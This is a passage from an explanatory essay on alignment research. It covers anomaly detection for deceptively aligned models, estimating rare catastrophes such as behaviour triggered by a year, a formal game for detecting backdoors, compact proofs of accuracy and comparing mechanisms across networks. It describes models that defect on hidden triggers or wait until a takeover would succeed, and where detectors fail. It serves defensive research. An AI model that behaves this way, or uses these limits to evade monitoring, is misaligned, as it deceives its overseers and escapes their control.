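The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Xu conceded that a detector which flags every broken regularity would also flag a harmless model trained before 2024 when it sees a date in 2024. Such false alarms are rare if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million clean cases, something never seen before should turn up only about once in a million. But people also want to use AI in new situations, such as Filan's example of a military command facing its first mutiny. One could describe the command's reasoning broadly enough that it counts as the same as before, but then "wait until a takeover would succeed" might also count as the same reasoning.

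The Alignment Research Center has a partial remedy, which uses two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and nobody tried to steal it in any of the trusted cases. If the AI now stops a thief with a new defence, the simple detector would flag this, because the diamond is safe for a new reason. However, the camera and the plate both still give normal readings because the diamond is in place, whereas a thief who tampers has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore look for the earliest cause that the two readings share, and accept new events that happen before it. The center put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

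False alarms are less damaging if people can respond by pausing the system and looking more closely. They are a serious problem if the system has to act immediately, or if people can't judge the flagged behaviour even after looking at it.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more definite goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to analyse a network's structure to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of catastrophe.

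Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random tests of the whole system to see it once. Someone who knew about the three events and their independence could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million tests in total.

Such tiny probabilities can matter because conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs from an earlier year almost never trigger this detection, but inputs in 2032 trigger it all the time. An estimate based on the model's structure might show that the probability isn't zero, but not what the model was trying to achieve.

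The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that makes such estimates possible. The center calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimates have to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they follow from the network's structure. The center has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing known about the structure suggests that the other inputs give similar outputs.

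A stronger version of the principle is that a second program could build the explanation while the network trains. This would take about as much computation as the training itself, so adding this safety measure would roughly double the total.

So far the results mostly concern networks with random parameters. By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had a method for random feed-forward networks that matched sampling in experiments, along with a sketch of a proof. It had also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. With the computing power needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, those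 are events with a probability of one in 100 million, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

This is progress on the mathematics, but a network with random parameters has learned nothing and so has no mesa-objective to find. The center hasn't shown that its methods work for a fully trained network of any useful size. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet", which seems right.

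### Backdoors as a game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns a simplified version of anomaly detection into a game with exact rules. An attacker hides a backdoor in a function, so that it gives a different answer on a secret trigger. A defender then tries to recognize the trigger. All the functions belong to a class F that both players know, and each maps an n-bit string to 0 or 1.

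1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines what the defender receives, which is either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must determine which pair it is.

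The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker already knew the trigger, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

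If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but they can't answer 1 to a small number and 0 to a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

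max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore reliable when the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/VC(F). A rarer backdoor is easier to recognize because the attacker needs a stranger function to produce it.

In the winning method, the defender relearns the function from a small random sample of inputs. The defender labels the sample using the function it received, then predicts the answer to the suspect input from these labels alone. A small sample will probably contain no input that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

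The general version of this method takes exponential time. The table shows what a defender can do in time polynomial in the input length, if ε is small enough.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once |
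| Boolean circuits of moderate size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| The same circuits with only logarithmic depth | Unknown |

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender only has to count the bits the tree tested. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If f and f* tested fewer than 60 bits of the trigger between them, they would also disagree on every other input with the same values for those bits, which is more inputs than the backdoor can affect. So at least one of them tests 30 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep less than once in a million times, since there are at most 1,000 such leaves and each receives at most one input in 2³⁰. A defender who rejects whenever the tree tests 30 or more bits will therefore almost always be right.

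This is the game's most encouraging result for anyone who wants to read a network's internals, because the defender wins by looking at how the function computed its answer, without relearning anything. The result for circuits is discouraging. The cryptographic limit discussed earlier concerns finding a backdoor from the weights alone, but here the defender is given the trigger and still can't do noticeably better than guessing.

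In the analogy with deceptive alignment, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger is an input on which it defects. A defender who won the game could tell that a model is defecting now, but not why. Christiano and colleagues point out that defence is possible in the game because the trigger is drawn at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger arises from the training data and the network's design. Relearning is also a doubtful remedy, because learning produced the deceptive model. However, a developer has records of the whole training process, which may help, since a defender in the circuit construction who knew the attacker's secret key could find the trigger easily.

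### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Researchers can also derive a guarantee from an explanation. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to try them all, but the researchers looked for shorter ways to prove that a network is accurate.

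The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one less, so the largest dominates, and the network copies whichever number gets the most weight. The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, which use different amounts of this explanation. The table gives averages over all the networks for three of them.

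| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the network's parts separately | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third shortens the proof comparatively little further and loses another 25 points.

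The guarantees weaken because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network contains 100 small unexplained effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. But unless a proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of patternless errors as the main obstacle to larger networks. The problem was severe even in the tiny networks they studied. One proof with about two million operations guaranteed 63% accuracy, but a version that treated the errors more crudely guaranteed only 0.0003%.

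*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Such proofs could help determine whether a network contains an optimizer if someone already had a hypothesis about how it searches. If the hypothesis "this network compares routes" led to a much shorter proof of good performance than any rival hypothesis, that would be evidence that the network compares routes. The theorem itself wouldn't establish this, because it concerns only accuracy.

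An accuracy bound also does little to rule out rare defections, because a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

### Do two networks work the same way?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to state what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

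To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If each is closer about half the time, nothing distinguishes the two networks and the score is 1.

They first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs with the same algorithm got high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. So the method distinguished networks whose outputs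 were nearly identical.

They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own mechanism to complete these sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 for models in the same family and 0.13 for models in different families. A researcher might therefore study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one with the same mechanism.

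This suggests a way to look for an optimizer without defining one. Someone could build a network that is known to search, as the engineers of TreeQN did, train it on the same task as a suspect network, and compare the two. A high similarity score would be evidence that the suspect network also searches. A low score would mean less, because there are many ways to search. The comparison would also have to distinguish two networks that run the same search for different things, such as doors and red objects. Sun and Toneva compared different algorithms for the same goal, so their results don't show whether the comparison can do this.
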